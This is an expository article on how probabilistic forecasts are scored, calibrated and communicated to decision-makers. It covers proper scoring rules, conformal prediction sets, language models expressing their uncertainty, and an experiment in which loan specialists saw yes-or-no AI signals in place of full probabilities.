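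*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the same decomposition to estimate a score from one bit per case. The method draws a random threshold, checks only whether the model's probability is above it, and weights the resulting loss so that the estimate is correct on average. For the Brier score, drawing thresholds uniformly adds a variance of at most 1/3 per case. Log loss has no such per-case limit, because the value can be enormous when a model gives almost no chance to something that then happens.

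Scoring forecasts by accuracy, the share of right answers, assumes a single reader with a decision threshold of 50%. Few real decisions have a threshold of exactly 50%. In prostate cancer screening, it would mean treating a missed cancer and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the papers at the two non-healthcare conferences reported accuracy, while the Brier score and log loss were rare.

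Averaging over every threshold can also be unrealistic. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the Brier score includes unrealistic readers, such as a doctor who would order a biopsy only if cancer were 95% certain. Flores and colleagues accept the objection and average over only the plausible range. In the software example, if the sender knows that every reader's threshold is between 5% and 20%, a single flag at about 13% keeps each reader's regret to 0.0022 or less. Guaranteeing the same limit for readers with any threshold would take eight equal bands. But the flag doesn't help readers with thresholds below about 7%, because they hold everything whether or not they see it.

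Choosing a distortion measure therefore means making an assumption about who will use the forecast to decide. Squared error, even when chosen only because it is standard, gives a reader with a threshold of 95% the same weight as one with a threshold of 5%.

Choosing a loss that suits the likely readers may matter less in training than in evaluation. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) compared log loss with losses designed for uncertain thresholds. When the model could represent the truth, log loss gave the lowest worst-case regret on average. The tailored losses did better when the model was too simple for the data. Both tests used synthetic data and one family of linear models, so they provide little evidence about large neural networks.

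### Turning a decision into a score

Any decision problem also defines a proper scoring rule, in which the reader takes the best action for the reported probability and the forecaster's score is the reader's payoff. If a forecaster believes 30% but reports 60%, the reader takes the action that is best at 60%. At 30%, that action can't have a higher expected payoff than the one the reader would otherwise have taken, so misreporting can't raise the forecaster's expected score.

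A score becomes a decision problem if the reader's possible actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 and her payoff is the score of the number she picks. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) state in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* that bounded proper scoring rules correspond one-to-one with the payoffs of people who respond optimally in bounded decision problems.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give a geometric version, in which a curve shows the best expected payoff a reader can get at each probability. The curve is always convex because at each probability it follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. If she acts on q when the true probability is p, her regret is the gap at p between the curve and the line that was best at q. Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the software reader, the curve is two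 straight lines that meet at t, so the gap is zero if p and q are on the same side of t and |p − t| otherwise. For the smooth curve given by negative entropy, the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

A score based on a single reader's threshold is proper but gives weak incentives. If the threshold is 0.2, a forecaster who believes 30% scores just as well by reporting 90%, because both are above the threshold and lead the reader to the same decision. Honesty is strictly better than every alternative only if the score puts some weight throughout the range of thresholds. So a sender with many unknown readers should train and test its probabilities on the Brier score or log loss, even if each reader needs only one bit.

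### The information bottleneck

One attempt to avoid choosing a loss comes from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. They objected that rate-distortion theory requires someone to specify a distortion function first, and that an arbitrary choice of function is an arbitrary choice of which features matter. In their method the designer instead names a variable of interest. For the software forecaster, let X be the test logs, Y whether there is a fault, and M the message. The method minimises

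I(M; X) − β I(M; Y),

so it keeps as little as possible about the logs and as much as possible about the fault, with β setting the exchange rate.

The solution has the same exponential form as the best rule for one known decision:

p(m|x) = p(m) e^(−β D) / Z(x),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of Y given the logs and its distribution given the message. The divergence comes out of the mathematics, and Tishby and colleagues therefore considered it natural to treat it as the "correct" distortion for this setting.

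For a yes-or-no outcome, though, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the regret of the crowd behind log loss, so using the method means assuming that mix of readers. In the software example, knowing p exactly gives 0.279 bits of information about whether there is a fault. The flag at 50% keeps 0.189 of those bits and the flag at 20% keeps 0.129. The 50% flag is better by this measure, yet it is worthless to the reader with t = 0.2. The bottleneck is a reasonable default for a sender who knows which outcome matters but nothing about the stakes. A sender who knows something about the stakes can do better by using that knowledge.

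### When the probabilities are wrong

So far p has been the true probability. Real systems estimate p with error, so a sender can ask how much readers lose by treating its estimates as correct.

Full calibration is hard even to check for reports with several possible answers. Among all cases given the same distribution, say 75% pneumonia, 15% heart failure and 10% clot, the three diagnoses must occur in those proportions. With probabilities rounded to the nearest 5 points, there are 231 possible distributions for three diagnoses and 230,230 for seven, most of which would never come up often enough to test.

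Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed testing predictions only for errors that readers could notice. A system is decision calibrated for a family of readers if the average loss each reader would calculate from the predictions matches the average loss she actually suffers, both under her own best decision rule and under the rules that suit the other readers. She then can't do better by using another reader's rule, and she knows in advance what loss to expect. If the readers choose among a limited number of actions, the data required grows only polynomially with the number of actions and possible answers, whereas full calibration needs exponentially many examples.

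Zhao and colleagues also showed which readers the older, weaker kinds of calibration serve. One common kind requires only that top answers given 80% be right 80% of the time. This is enough for someone who either accepts the top answer or says "I don't know" for a fixed penalty, but not for the doctor deciding on a scan, because it doesn't check lower-ranked probabilities such as the 10% for a clot.

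*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) turned the idea into a measure. The usual statistic, expected calibration error, is the average distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives half the days a 40% chance of rain and the other half a 60% chance. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the error is 20 percentage points. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing from this error, because both forecasts are on the correct side of 50%.

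Another reader could lose a good deal. If getting wet is a loss of 1 for her and carrying the umbrella is a loss of just under 0.4, she carries it whenever the forecast is 40%, though the real chance of rain on those days is 20%. On those days, which are half of the total, she loses almost 0.2 more on average than if she had left it at home, or almost 0.1 a day overall. Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss is the most that any reader with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain, on average, if the forecasts were corrected to the observed frequencies. It is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice that error.

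Gopalan and Hu show that both ends of this range are possible, so a calibration error of 5 points can be a serious problem for some readers or almost no problem for anyone. Suppose the forecast is always 50% and the true rate is 55%. A reader who is paid 1 for each correct guess has no reason to prefer either outcome, and if she always picks the less likely one, she is right 45% of the time instead of 55%. Now suppose the forecasts range widely and each is 5 points too high. The calibration error is again 5 points, but a reader chooses wrongly only when her threshold for acting falls between the forecast and the true rate. This is rare and she loses little when it happens, so the decision loss is at most about 0.0026.

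*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that in general no finite amount of data is enough to estimate calibration decision loss even roughly. If a model outputs thousands of different probabilities, such as 0.7001 and 0.7002, each may occur only once, and one outcome doesn't reveal the true frequency at that value. The paper therefore limits which corrections to the forecasts count. When corrections must preserve the order of the forecasts, a moderate sample is enough. When corrections may be any smooth function, estimation is again impossible, which is surprising because smoothness makes other calibration measures easy to estimate.

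A sender that doesn't know its readers can correct its forecasts once for all of them. In the same work, Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, an old procedure called pool adjacent violators does about as well for every proper loss as the best order-preserving correction chosen for that loss alone. The procedure starts with the observed frequency at each forecast value and merges neighbours that are out of order. If events given 10%, 20% and 30% happened 5%, 25% and 15% of the time, with equally many cases of each, it merges the last two and reports 20% for both.

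Tiny errors can still do great damage near a reader's threshold. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives 50.01% on half of the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Moving each forecast by a hundredth of a point, to 50%, would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, but a reader who uses the original ones with a threshold of 50% is wrong every day. Rounding to the nearest percent would fix this by merging both forecasts into 50%, while rounding down would keep them separate, at 50% and 49%.

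Any fixed set of bands can have an edge in the wrong place, so Hartline and colleagues add random noise to the forecasts instead. If a forecaster's average distance from a calibrated one is ε, noise can reduce the decision loss to the order of √ε, and they prove that no correction of this kind can guarantee a better order. In the example, a reader who had noticed that the two numbers were swapped would have a perfect forecast, and adding noise would ruin it.

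### When a list is the better report

A prediction set lists possible answers without their probabilities, so it tells the reader less than a full report. Its main advantage is that the sender can guarantee how often it contains the truth, even if the model's probabilities are poor. The standard method, split conformal prediction, takes cases with known answers that the model didn't train on and scores each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, it finds the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.88, every future set includes each answer to which the model gives at least 12%. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, and it holds only on average across cases, so the sets might contain the truth 98% of the time for easy patients and 70% for hard ones.

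Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that a list of possible outcomes suits a reader who cares about value at risk, which is the best result she can count on with a stated probability. If she wants a result she can count on 90% of the time, she needs only a well-designed list. She works out the worst result each action could give across the outcomes on the list, then picks the action whose worst result is best. Kiyani and colleagues prove that she does as well with such a list as she would knowing the full distribution. A reader who cares about her average result should instead get calibrated probabilities and act as if they were true.

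In the software example, this reader needs only a flag. Suppose that in each case the list may omit the truth with probability at most α. The shortest list then leaves out "fault" exactly when p is at or below α, and the reader ships. Otherwise the list includes "fault" and she holds. The list therefore acts as a single bit that indicates whether p exceeds α, which is also ideal for a reader who cares about averages if her threshold t equals α.

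The pneumonia patient shows that this kind of risk aversion can be less cautious than it sounds. If the patient has a 10% chance of a clot, a doctor who cares about her average loss orders the scan. A doctor who wants a result she can count on 90% of the time skips it, because skipping it does no harm 90% of the time. If she demands 95% certainty instead, the list has to include the clot, and she orders the scan too. Value at risk ignores how bad the remaining outcomes are, so choosing the tolerance well is essential.

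The best list also depends on the reader's payoffs. It contains every outcome in which the chosen action delivers the promised result, so it may not be the shortest list or the list of the most probable answers. When the guarantee only has to hold on average across cases, the best design allows more errors where covering an unlikely outcome would require a burdensome precaution. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation, lists designed this way gave better results than standard ones at the same level of safety. But the sender has to know the reader's payoffs to design them, so lists don't solve the problem of serving many readers.

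Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, are more doubtful that lists help people. A rational reader knows how to use a correct probability for each outcome, but a list doesn't show which of its items are more likely, so there is no single right way to use it. The researchers describe several strategies people might follow, which can lead to opposite actions. Suppose the doctor reads "pneumonia or heart failure", a list with 90% coverage. If she splits her belief equally between the two, she gives a clot no probability and skips the scan. If she reserves 10% for unlisted diagnoses, and a clot is the only one, she orders the scan. Trials have tested how people use such lists, and the results are relevant to choosing which cases to show them.

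### Readers who don't respond optimally

All these results assume that the reader makes the best possible use of the information she gets. Flores and colleagues say theirs assume that she treats the model's score as a probability and acts at the threshold that matches her costs, and that faults are as common in use as they were in testing. The calculation for bands also requires her to know the average probability within each band.

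A careful reader can still go wrong if she has information the model lacks. Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability calibrated on the medical record may not be calibrated once the doctor has also examined the patient. If she has noticed a swollen leg, the system's 10% chance of a clot may be far too low for this patient, and acting on that figure alone would ignore what she saw. An ideal report would combine the record with her observations and be calibrated for both, but few organisations know what their experts observe beyond the record.

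A developer can also build the reader's stakes into training by giving more weight to missed faults. With a weight of 4 on faults and 1 on sound updates, a model that would otherwise report a 20% chance of a fault reports 50%, so a reader with t = 0.2 can act at 50%. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that it is usually better to train for accurate probabilities and account for the stakes afterwards. Weighted training can make a model learn fewer distinctions, and later adjustment can't recover the ones it missed. Under the paper's conditions, accurate probabilities are at least as good for every reader who maximises their expected payoff. These conditions need checking, because for the weighted log loss in this example, the main one is only guaranteed to hold if neither weight exceeds 1.

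Gans's conclusion can reverse when using a probability takes mental effort, as in models of rational inattention. A system that applies the threshold itself may then serve the reader better. In the software example, suppose the reader with t = 0.2 sees the exact probability but ships whenever the chance of a fault is below 50%. She ships half of the updates, a quarter of which are faulty, and holds the other half. Her average loss is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.225, more than the 0.20 she would lose with no forecast. With the flag at 20% she would lose 0.18, but only a sender who knew her threshold could set it there.

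## Putting a language model's range of answers into a sentence

The software forecaster already had a probability and only had to decide how finely to report it. A chatbot produces text, and its uncertainty shows up as variation between its answers to the same question. If someone asks a model for the main city of France 50 times, most of its answers might name Paris, some adding that the government sits there, and a few might name Toulouse or Marseille. The user normally sees only one answer. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) asked whether one short text could represent all 50 answers, and built a score for how closely it does.

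### What a perfect summary preserves

Let A be the sampled answers, S the summary, and B the next answer the model would give to the same question. Kirchhof and colleagues call a summary ideal if

I(A; B) = I(S; B),

where I is mutual information, as in rate-distortion theory. The samples carry information about the next answer because they show how the model tends to respond to this question. A summary of them can't carry more, and an ideal one carries just as much.

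Suppose a model has two possible answers to every question. On half of the questions it gives the more likely answer 90% of the time, and on the other half 60%. Knowing which half a question belongs to provides 0.09 bits of information about whether the model's next answer will be the more likely one. A summary that names only the more likely answer loses all of that information, but adding "almost certainly" for the first half and "probably" for the second keeps it.

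The condition has an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Someone who has read only the summary should predict the next answer with the same probabilities as someone who has read every sample:

p(B | A) = p(B | S).

Statisticians call such a summary predictively sufficient.

Nobody can compare the probabilities of all possible sentences, so Kirchhof and colleagues break the problem into single words. They prove that the condition holds exactly when the two readers would also make the same predictions for any one missing word, given the rest of the answer. The proof works because replacing one word at a time can turn any answer into any other. If the readers agree on how much each replacement changes the probability, they agree on the relative probability of any two answers. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they must then agree on all of them. (The proof assumes that no word ever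 has a probability of exactly zero.)

### The missing-word test

The SelfReflect score turns this into a procedure:

1. Sample 50 answers from the model and obtain a summary by whatever method is on trial.
2. Sample a new answer and blank out one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
3. Ask a second language model, the judge, to fill the gap, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 samples.
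4. Measure the distance between the judge's two predictions.
5. Repeat this for every word except very common ones, for 50 new answers to each of 1,000 questions, and take the average.

In the paper's illustration, the summary gives Edmund Barton 70% and mentions Andrew Fisher and "Edmund Deakin" as alternatives. After reading the summary, the judge gives Barton 70%, Deakin 28% and Fisher 1%. After reading the samples instead, the judge gives Barton 78%, Deakin 18% and Fisher 1%. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total of probability moved, weighted by how far it moves, that turns one distribution into the other. The test treats all words as equally far apart, so the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. In this example, 10 percentage points move from Deakin, 8 to Barton and 2 to other words, so the distance is 0.10. Australia never had a prime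 minister called Edmund Deakin (Alfred Deakin was the second), but a faithful summary has to include the name if the model's samples do.

The calculation of the 0.10 leaves out one step. The method first takes the fifth root of each probability and rescales the results, because the judge would otherwise put nearly all the probability on one word and almost none on its synonyms. A word that was 70 times as likely as another ends up only 2.3 times as likely.

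The usual judge is Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. A version ten times larger did about as well, while one with half a billion parameters failed to distinguish good summaries from bad. The full test takes 67 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, or about 32 GPU-seconds per question. A rougher test with 500 questions and 10 samples takes 9 minutes. These times are practical for developers comparing methods, but few would run the test before every reply.

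### How well the score works

The main validation of SelfReflect used 3,000 questions from three datasets. For each question, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a good summary of a model's answers, a bad one with altered facts, and an almost-good one that was accurate but left out some possibilities and details. SelfReflect gave the good summary a better score than the bad one in 98.8% of pairs, and a better score than the almost-good one in 93.2%. A language model that rated each summary from 0 to 10 did nearly as well against the bad summaries, at 98.3%, but it was very poor at spotting omissions and gave the good summary a better score than the almost-good one in only 47.3% of pairs.

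Five human raters also chose between pairs of summaries for 200 questions, and SelfReflect's score matched the majority's choices almost as well as the raters matched one another (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). The score was noisier on multiple-choice questions where the summaries contained exact percentages, and the language-model judge tracked the true distance slightly better for individual questions of that kind.

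A worked example in the paper shows how the score penalizes different mistakes. A model gave seven answers to the question of who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics: Wilhelm Röntgen (the correct answer) four times, Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman together twice, and Henri Becquerel once.

| Summary | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Röntgen | 0.102 |
| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly one of the others | 0.092 |
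| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly one of the others | 0.084 |
| The same, plus Röntgen's discovery of X-rays | 0.078 |

Naming the wrong favourite worsens the score by 0.008, hardly more than the 0.006 for leaving out the X-rays. The Becquerel summary scores better than the one that names only Röntgen, and it carries more information about the samples, but a reader who needs a single name would get the wrong one from it.

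### Models are poor at describing their own answers

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 20 models. They asked each model to summarize all the answers it considered possible, both with and without reasoning first, and compared the summaries with its plain answer. The summaries had the right format but often listed the wrong possibilities. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the plain answer scored 0.091, the summary 0.094, and the summary after reasoning 0.096 (lower is better). Asking for a summary improved no model's score by more than 0.002 over its plain answer.

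Sampling answers first worked much better. When the researchers drew 20 answers from Qwen 2.5 72B and asked it to summarise them, the score improved to 0.084. Every model except the smallest improved. On one subset of questions, people who summarised the samples by hand scored 0.090 and the model scored 0.088, so the models can write a good summary when given the answers. Sampling and summarising took 4.5 seconds on average, against 1.6 for a plain answer, but the summaries contained the correct answer more often (76.0% of cases against 71.3%).

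In summaries written without the samples, hedging was almost unrelated to how much the answers varied. Qwen 2.5 72B's summaries offered several possibilities 85% of the time when its answers disagreed and two-thirds of the time when they all agreed, which happened on 54% of the questions. On these figures, knowing whether a summary hedges gives a reader only about 0.03 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit, about whether the model's answers vary.

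Fine-tuning a model on 10,000 good summaries improved its results on the questions it had trained on but not on new ones. The models tested were all open models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Length and stakes

The SelfReflect score doesn't account for length, so in rate-distortion terms it measures distortion but not rate. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that pasting all 50 sampled answers together would probably score very well, and they ask researchers to report length alongside the score. At the average length of a plain answer, 50 samples come to about 870 words, which would take nearly four minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed. A summary made from 20 samples averages about 37 words, which would take about nine seconds.

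It also treats equally common answers alike, even when one matters more to the reader's decision. Suppose a model names pneumonia in 80% of its samples, heart failure in 10% and a blood clot in the lung in 10%. A summary that omits heart failure should score about the same as one that omits the clot. For the doctor deciding whether to order a scan, omitting heart failure makes no difference, but omitting the clot could lead her to skip the scan, with a regret of 5 points. Taking the fifth root raises the penalty for omitting any rare answer, including those that can be left out harmlessly.

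Sampling can also miss a rare answer. An answer with a 10% probability fails to appear in 10 samples 35% of the time, and in 20 samples 12% of the time. The doctor's threshold for a scan is a 5% chance of a clot, and she would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a 5% answer at least once. For a decision like hers, it makes more sense to ask the model directly for the probability of a clot, though that probability then has to be calibrated.

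### Teaching models to hedge

A less ambitious goal is for a model to convey how sure it is of the one answer it gives. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to do this with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions. For each answer, they estimated the model's confidence as the share of the other samples that didn't contradict it. Another language model then added a matching hedge to the answer, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70%, or "certain" above 90%. They fine-tuned the original model on these hedged answers. They didn't need to know which answers were correct. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training each model about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU.

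They measured the result with a version of F, the score that Gani and colleagues used to compare wording with confidence. For this version, they sorted answers into ten bands by confidence, averaged F within each band, and then averaged those averages.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
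| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The 13B model did almost as well on two other question sets, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points compared with the plain prompt.

A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on this scale, because F then equals the model's confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands. A model that called every answer "possible", with a decisiveness of 0.5, would be off by only 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. That is close to the tuned models' scores, even though its hedges would not help users decide which answers to doubt. The tuned 13B model did more than this, since its hedges ranged from "impossible" to "certain". If it had used the same mix of hedges at random, it would have scored about 0.63.

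Prompting alone can also raise the score. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and often sounded certain even when their answers varied widely. In the MetaFaith method, a language model writes instructions that describe the chatbot as highly aware of its own confidence and give examples of hedging language. These instructions raised average scores by up to 0.30, with little effect on accuracy. In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting answers to those produced by a simple request for uncertainty.

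On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, the best MetaFaith score was 0.75, for GPT-4o mini. A model that hedged every answer with "possible" would score the same, so we can't tell from the score alone whether GPT-4o mini learned when to hedge. However, the instructions had to mention self-awareness to get the full effect. With only examples of hedging, GPT-4o mini scored 0.69.

Liu and colleagues also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. One method, which has the model state relevant facts and reflect on them before answering, cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

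Faithful Uncertainty Tuning succeeded where Kirchhof and colleagues' training failed, probably because its task is easier. A model only has to express its confidence in the answer it gives, not name the other answers it might have given. For the pneumonia patient, it could learn to write "quite likely pneumonia" without mentioning a clot.

### Is variation between answers a belief?

All these methods except the last kind treat the spread of a model's answers as its belief distribution. This leads to some odd wording from the tuned model. On PopQA, the tuned OLMo 2 13B attached "impossible" to 34% of its answers and "almost impossible" to another 20%. When a model's guesses are spread over dozens of film directors, each name has a share below 10%, which the table of hedges turns into "impossible", even though the name may be the model's best guess. A person in that position would say "I don't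 know, but maybe Bryan Elsley."

Answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to doubt about the facts. "Main city" could mean the capital or the largest port, so different answers about France may reflect different readings of the question. The spread also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. A model that gives two one-word answers in a 70:30 ratio at the standard temperature gives them in a ratio of about 84:16 at half that temperature, with no change in what it has learned. A model that has learned a common misconception may also give the same wrong answer every time.

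In a footnote, Kirchhof and colleagues define what a model "deems possible" as the answers it could give if someone sampled it repeatedly. Under that definition, the samples are the right standard. But most readers want to know who Australia's first prime minister was, and care about the model's next answer only as evidence. The sample frequencies are useful to these readers to the extent that the frequencies are calibrated, which developers have to check. Until developers have checked this, "7 out of 10 attempts gave Barton" is a safer report than "I'm 70% sure it was Barton."

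Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained confidence against correct answers instead. Their model states a confidence p after answering, and receives a reward of 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is c, the expected reward is

c(2p − p²) − (1 − c)p² = 2cp − p²,

which is highest when p = c. The rule is a Brier score with its sign reversed, plus one point for a right answer.

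Training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model's Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Reporting 36% confidence every time would have given a score of about 0.23, so the model didn't narrow the gap that way. The share of errors that the researchers classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

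Guo and colleagues examined the model's internal activations and concluded that a weak confidence signal was already there and that training mainly improved how the model put it into words. If so, a model can contain information about its own reliability that doesn't show up in its usual wording or in a count of its answers. This fits Gani and colleagues' finding that different methods give quite different estimates of a model's confidence.

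In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Inserting the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 57%, so the marker is a one-bit flag with a threshold that the designers chose.

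Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. In a system that used the marker to decide when to look up more evidence, the trained model triggered a lookup for 88% of its wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from formatting, since the original model produced a proper final answer only 59% of the time.

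### When the reader is another model

None of these scores measures whether anyone makes better decisions. That is easier to test when the reader is also a machine. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an AI agent into two models that play text adventure games together. One keeps a list of statements about the game world, such as where an object is, and gives each statement one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other reads the list and chooses the next move.

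An agent built on Qwen3 4B completed 79.3% of its games with the seven labels and 65.3% with only "confirmed" and "unknown". For a smaller agent built on Qwen2.5 3B, the rates were 72.8% and 68.3%. Seven labels can carry up to 2.8 bits per statement, compared with 1 bit for two labels. The extra detail evidently helped both agents make decisions, though it helped the Qwen3 4B agent much more.

Agents that used a plain summary without labels did far worse, at 45.3% and 39.4%. But the model that wrote those summaries stayed fixed while the agents were trained, so a fairer comparison is with agents whose labelling model also stayed fixed, which completed 56.7% and 51.3%. Labels and structure therefore account for a gain of about 12 points, and training the labelling model together with the agent accounts for more than 20.

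The labels helped even though they were poor probabilities. Their Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 moves of a game, but calling every statement 50% likely would have scored 0.25. (Singh and colleagues describe their score as below that baseline, but the figures they report are above it.) The scoring may be partly responsible, because it counts "unknown" as a probability of zero. Poor calibration may also matter less here because the reading model could learn from experience how often statements its partner called "probable" were true, whereas someone using a chatbot for the first time has only the ordinary meaning of the word.

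### From a known probability to a phrase

The last step, choosing words for a probability, can go wrong even when the model doesn't have to estimate anything. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models simulated forecasts about events such as floods, cancer and good restaurant meals. Each forecast consisted of 100 sampled probabilities. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was.

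The models generally chose the same phrase when given the same forecast again, but they didn't reliably use stronger phrases for higher probabilities. A model might call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". The context could also change the phrase. Supplying the exact likelihood and a measure of the forecast's precision made the models less sensitive to context but didn't fix this ordering problem.

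The models did worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood, but that part of the test was harsh. Even the least precise forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and the most precise had less than 2. Someone could reasonably call all of them "highly certain", yet models lost points for leaving any of the seven phrases unused. Most of the models were also small, though GPT-5.4 was tested too.

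A developer who already has the number can avoid this problem by having ordinary software print it or look up the phrase in a fixed table. Numbers seem to be no harder for models to learn than words. When Eikema and colleagues trained a version of the 13B model to output a number, it scored 0.81 for faithfulness on PopQA, against 0.78 for the version that used hedges.

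## Loan officers shown a yes-or-no signal instead of a probability

Readers may misuse a probability even when software shows it exactly as the AI estimated it. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether people would decide better if they saw less information. They asked 149 American loan specialists, averaging 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real applications from Home Credit, an international lender. Coarsening a signal means merging several of its levels into one. Here it turned the AI's probability that an applicant would repay on time into a yes or a no.

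### Five versions of the same advice

Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. They always saw part of the application, including the loan amount, income, time in the current job and three credit scores. In one condition they saw nothing else, and in another they also saw the AI's probability. In the other three, they were told only whether that probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. They earned 10 cents for each good loan they approved or bad loan they denied, so the best policy was to approve whenever repayment was more likely than not. Under the theory, the 50% cut-off was therefore the best.

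| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and full probability | 69.8% |
| Application and yes or no at 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and yes or no at 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and yes or no at 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. Accuracy with the 50% signal was 4 percentage points higher than with the full probability and 6 points higher than with the application alone. The signal closed about a third of the gap between the full probability and 82%, or about 40% of the gap between the application alone and 82%. (The paper's introduction gives 40% for the gap from the full probability, but its accuracy figures fit the gap from the application alone better.) After adjusting for which applications people got, the signal's advantage over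 the full probability was 2.9 points, still statistically significant. The full probability was not significantly better than no AI.

The 50% signal also saved time. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with it, about 7% less than with the full probability.

When the specialists chose which kind of help they wanted at the end, 69 picked the full probability, 45 a yes-or-no signal, and 35 no AI. Those who picked the yes-or-no signal would give up 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus to have it, compared with 2.5 cents for those who picked the probability. But people weren't very good at picking what worked for them, since half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no signal chose the probability.

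The benefit also varied widely. Compared with the application alone, the 50% signal raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, though the two groups had done equally well without AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong fitted a statistical model of each specialist's decisions to find the best cut-off for that person. Under the model, 55% of specialists would stay at the 50% cut-off, 30% would move to the 70% cut-off and 15% would move to the 30% cut-off. The model predicts a further gain of 2.5 points from these changes, but it was fitted to only ten decisions per person in each condition, and the prediction still needs to be tested on new decisions.

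### Blackwell's theorem and the imperfect reader

These results look paradoxical, because anyone who sees "63%" also knows that the probability is above 50%. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this point. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, without knowing anything more about the truth. Blackwell's theorem states that one signal is at least as good as a second for every decision-maker, whatever her payoffs, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The "if" part holds because a reader with the first signal could garble it herself and then act as she would have acted on the second.

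Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that full disclosure is best for a reader who makes the best possible use of what she sees. It was not best for the loan specialists, so they must not have been using the information that well. Their decisions showed that they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application.

A small example shows how merging levels can correct this. Suppose the AI gives applicants a calibrated 10%, 40%, 60% or 90% chance of repaying, each equally often. The officer also forms her own impression, which is pure noise: 30% or 70% with equal chance. She should ignore it, but she averages it with the AI's probability and approves the loan if the result is above 50%.

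| AI's probability | Her impression is 30% | Her impression is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20%, deny | 40%, deny |
| 40% | 35%, deny | 55%, approve (mistake) |
| 60% | 45%, deny (mistake) | 65%, approve |
| 90% | 60%, approve | 80%, approve |

She is right 70% of the time, while following the AI would make her right 75% of the time. If she instead sees only whether the AI's probability is above 50%, "yes" means 60% or 90%, which averages 75%. Averaging that with an impression of 30% gives 52.5%, so she approves. By the same arithmetic, she always denies after a "no". Both mistakes disappear and her accuracy rises to 75%, because grouping the marginal cases, where she used to go wrong, with the strong ones makes her treat them as stronger than they are.

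The cut-off has to be in the right place. If "yes" covers only the 90% group, "no" covers everything from 10% to 60%, and the loan officer approves those applicants whenever her impression is 70%. Her accuracy falls to 60%, lower than when she sees the full probability.

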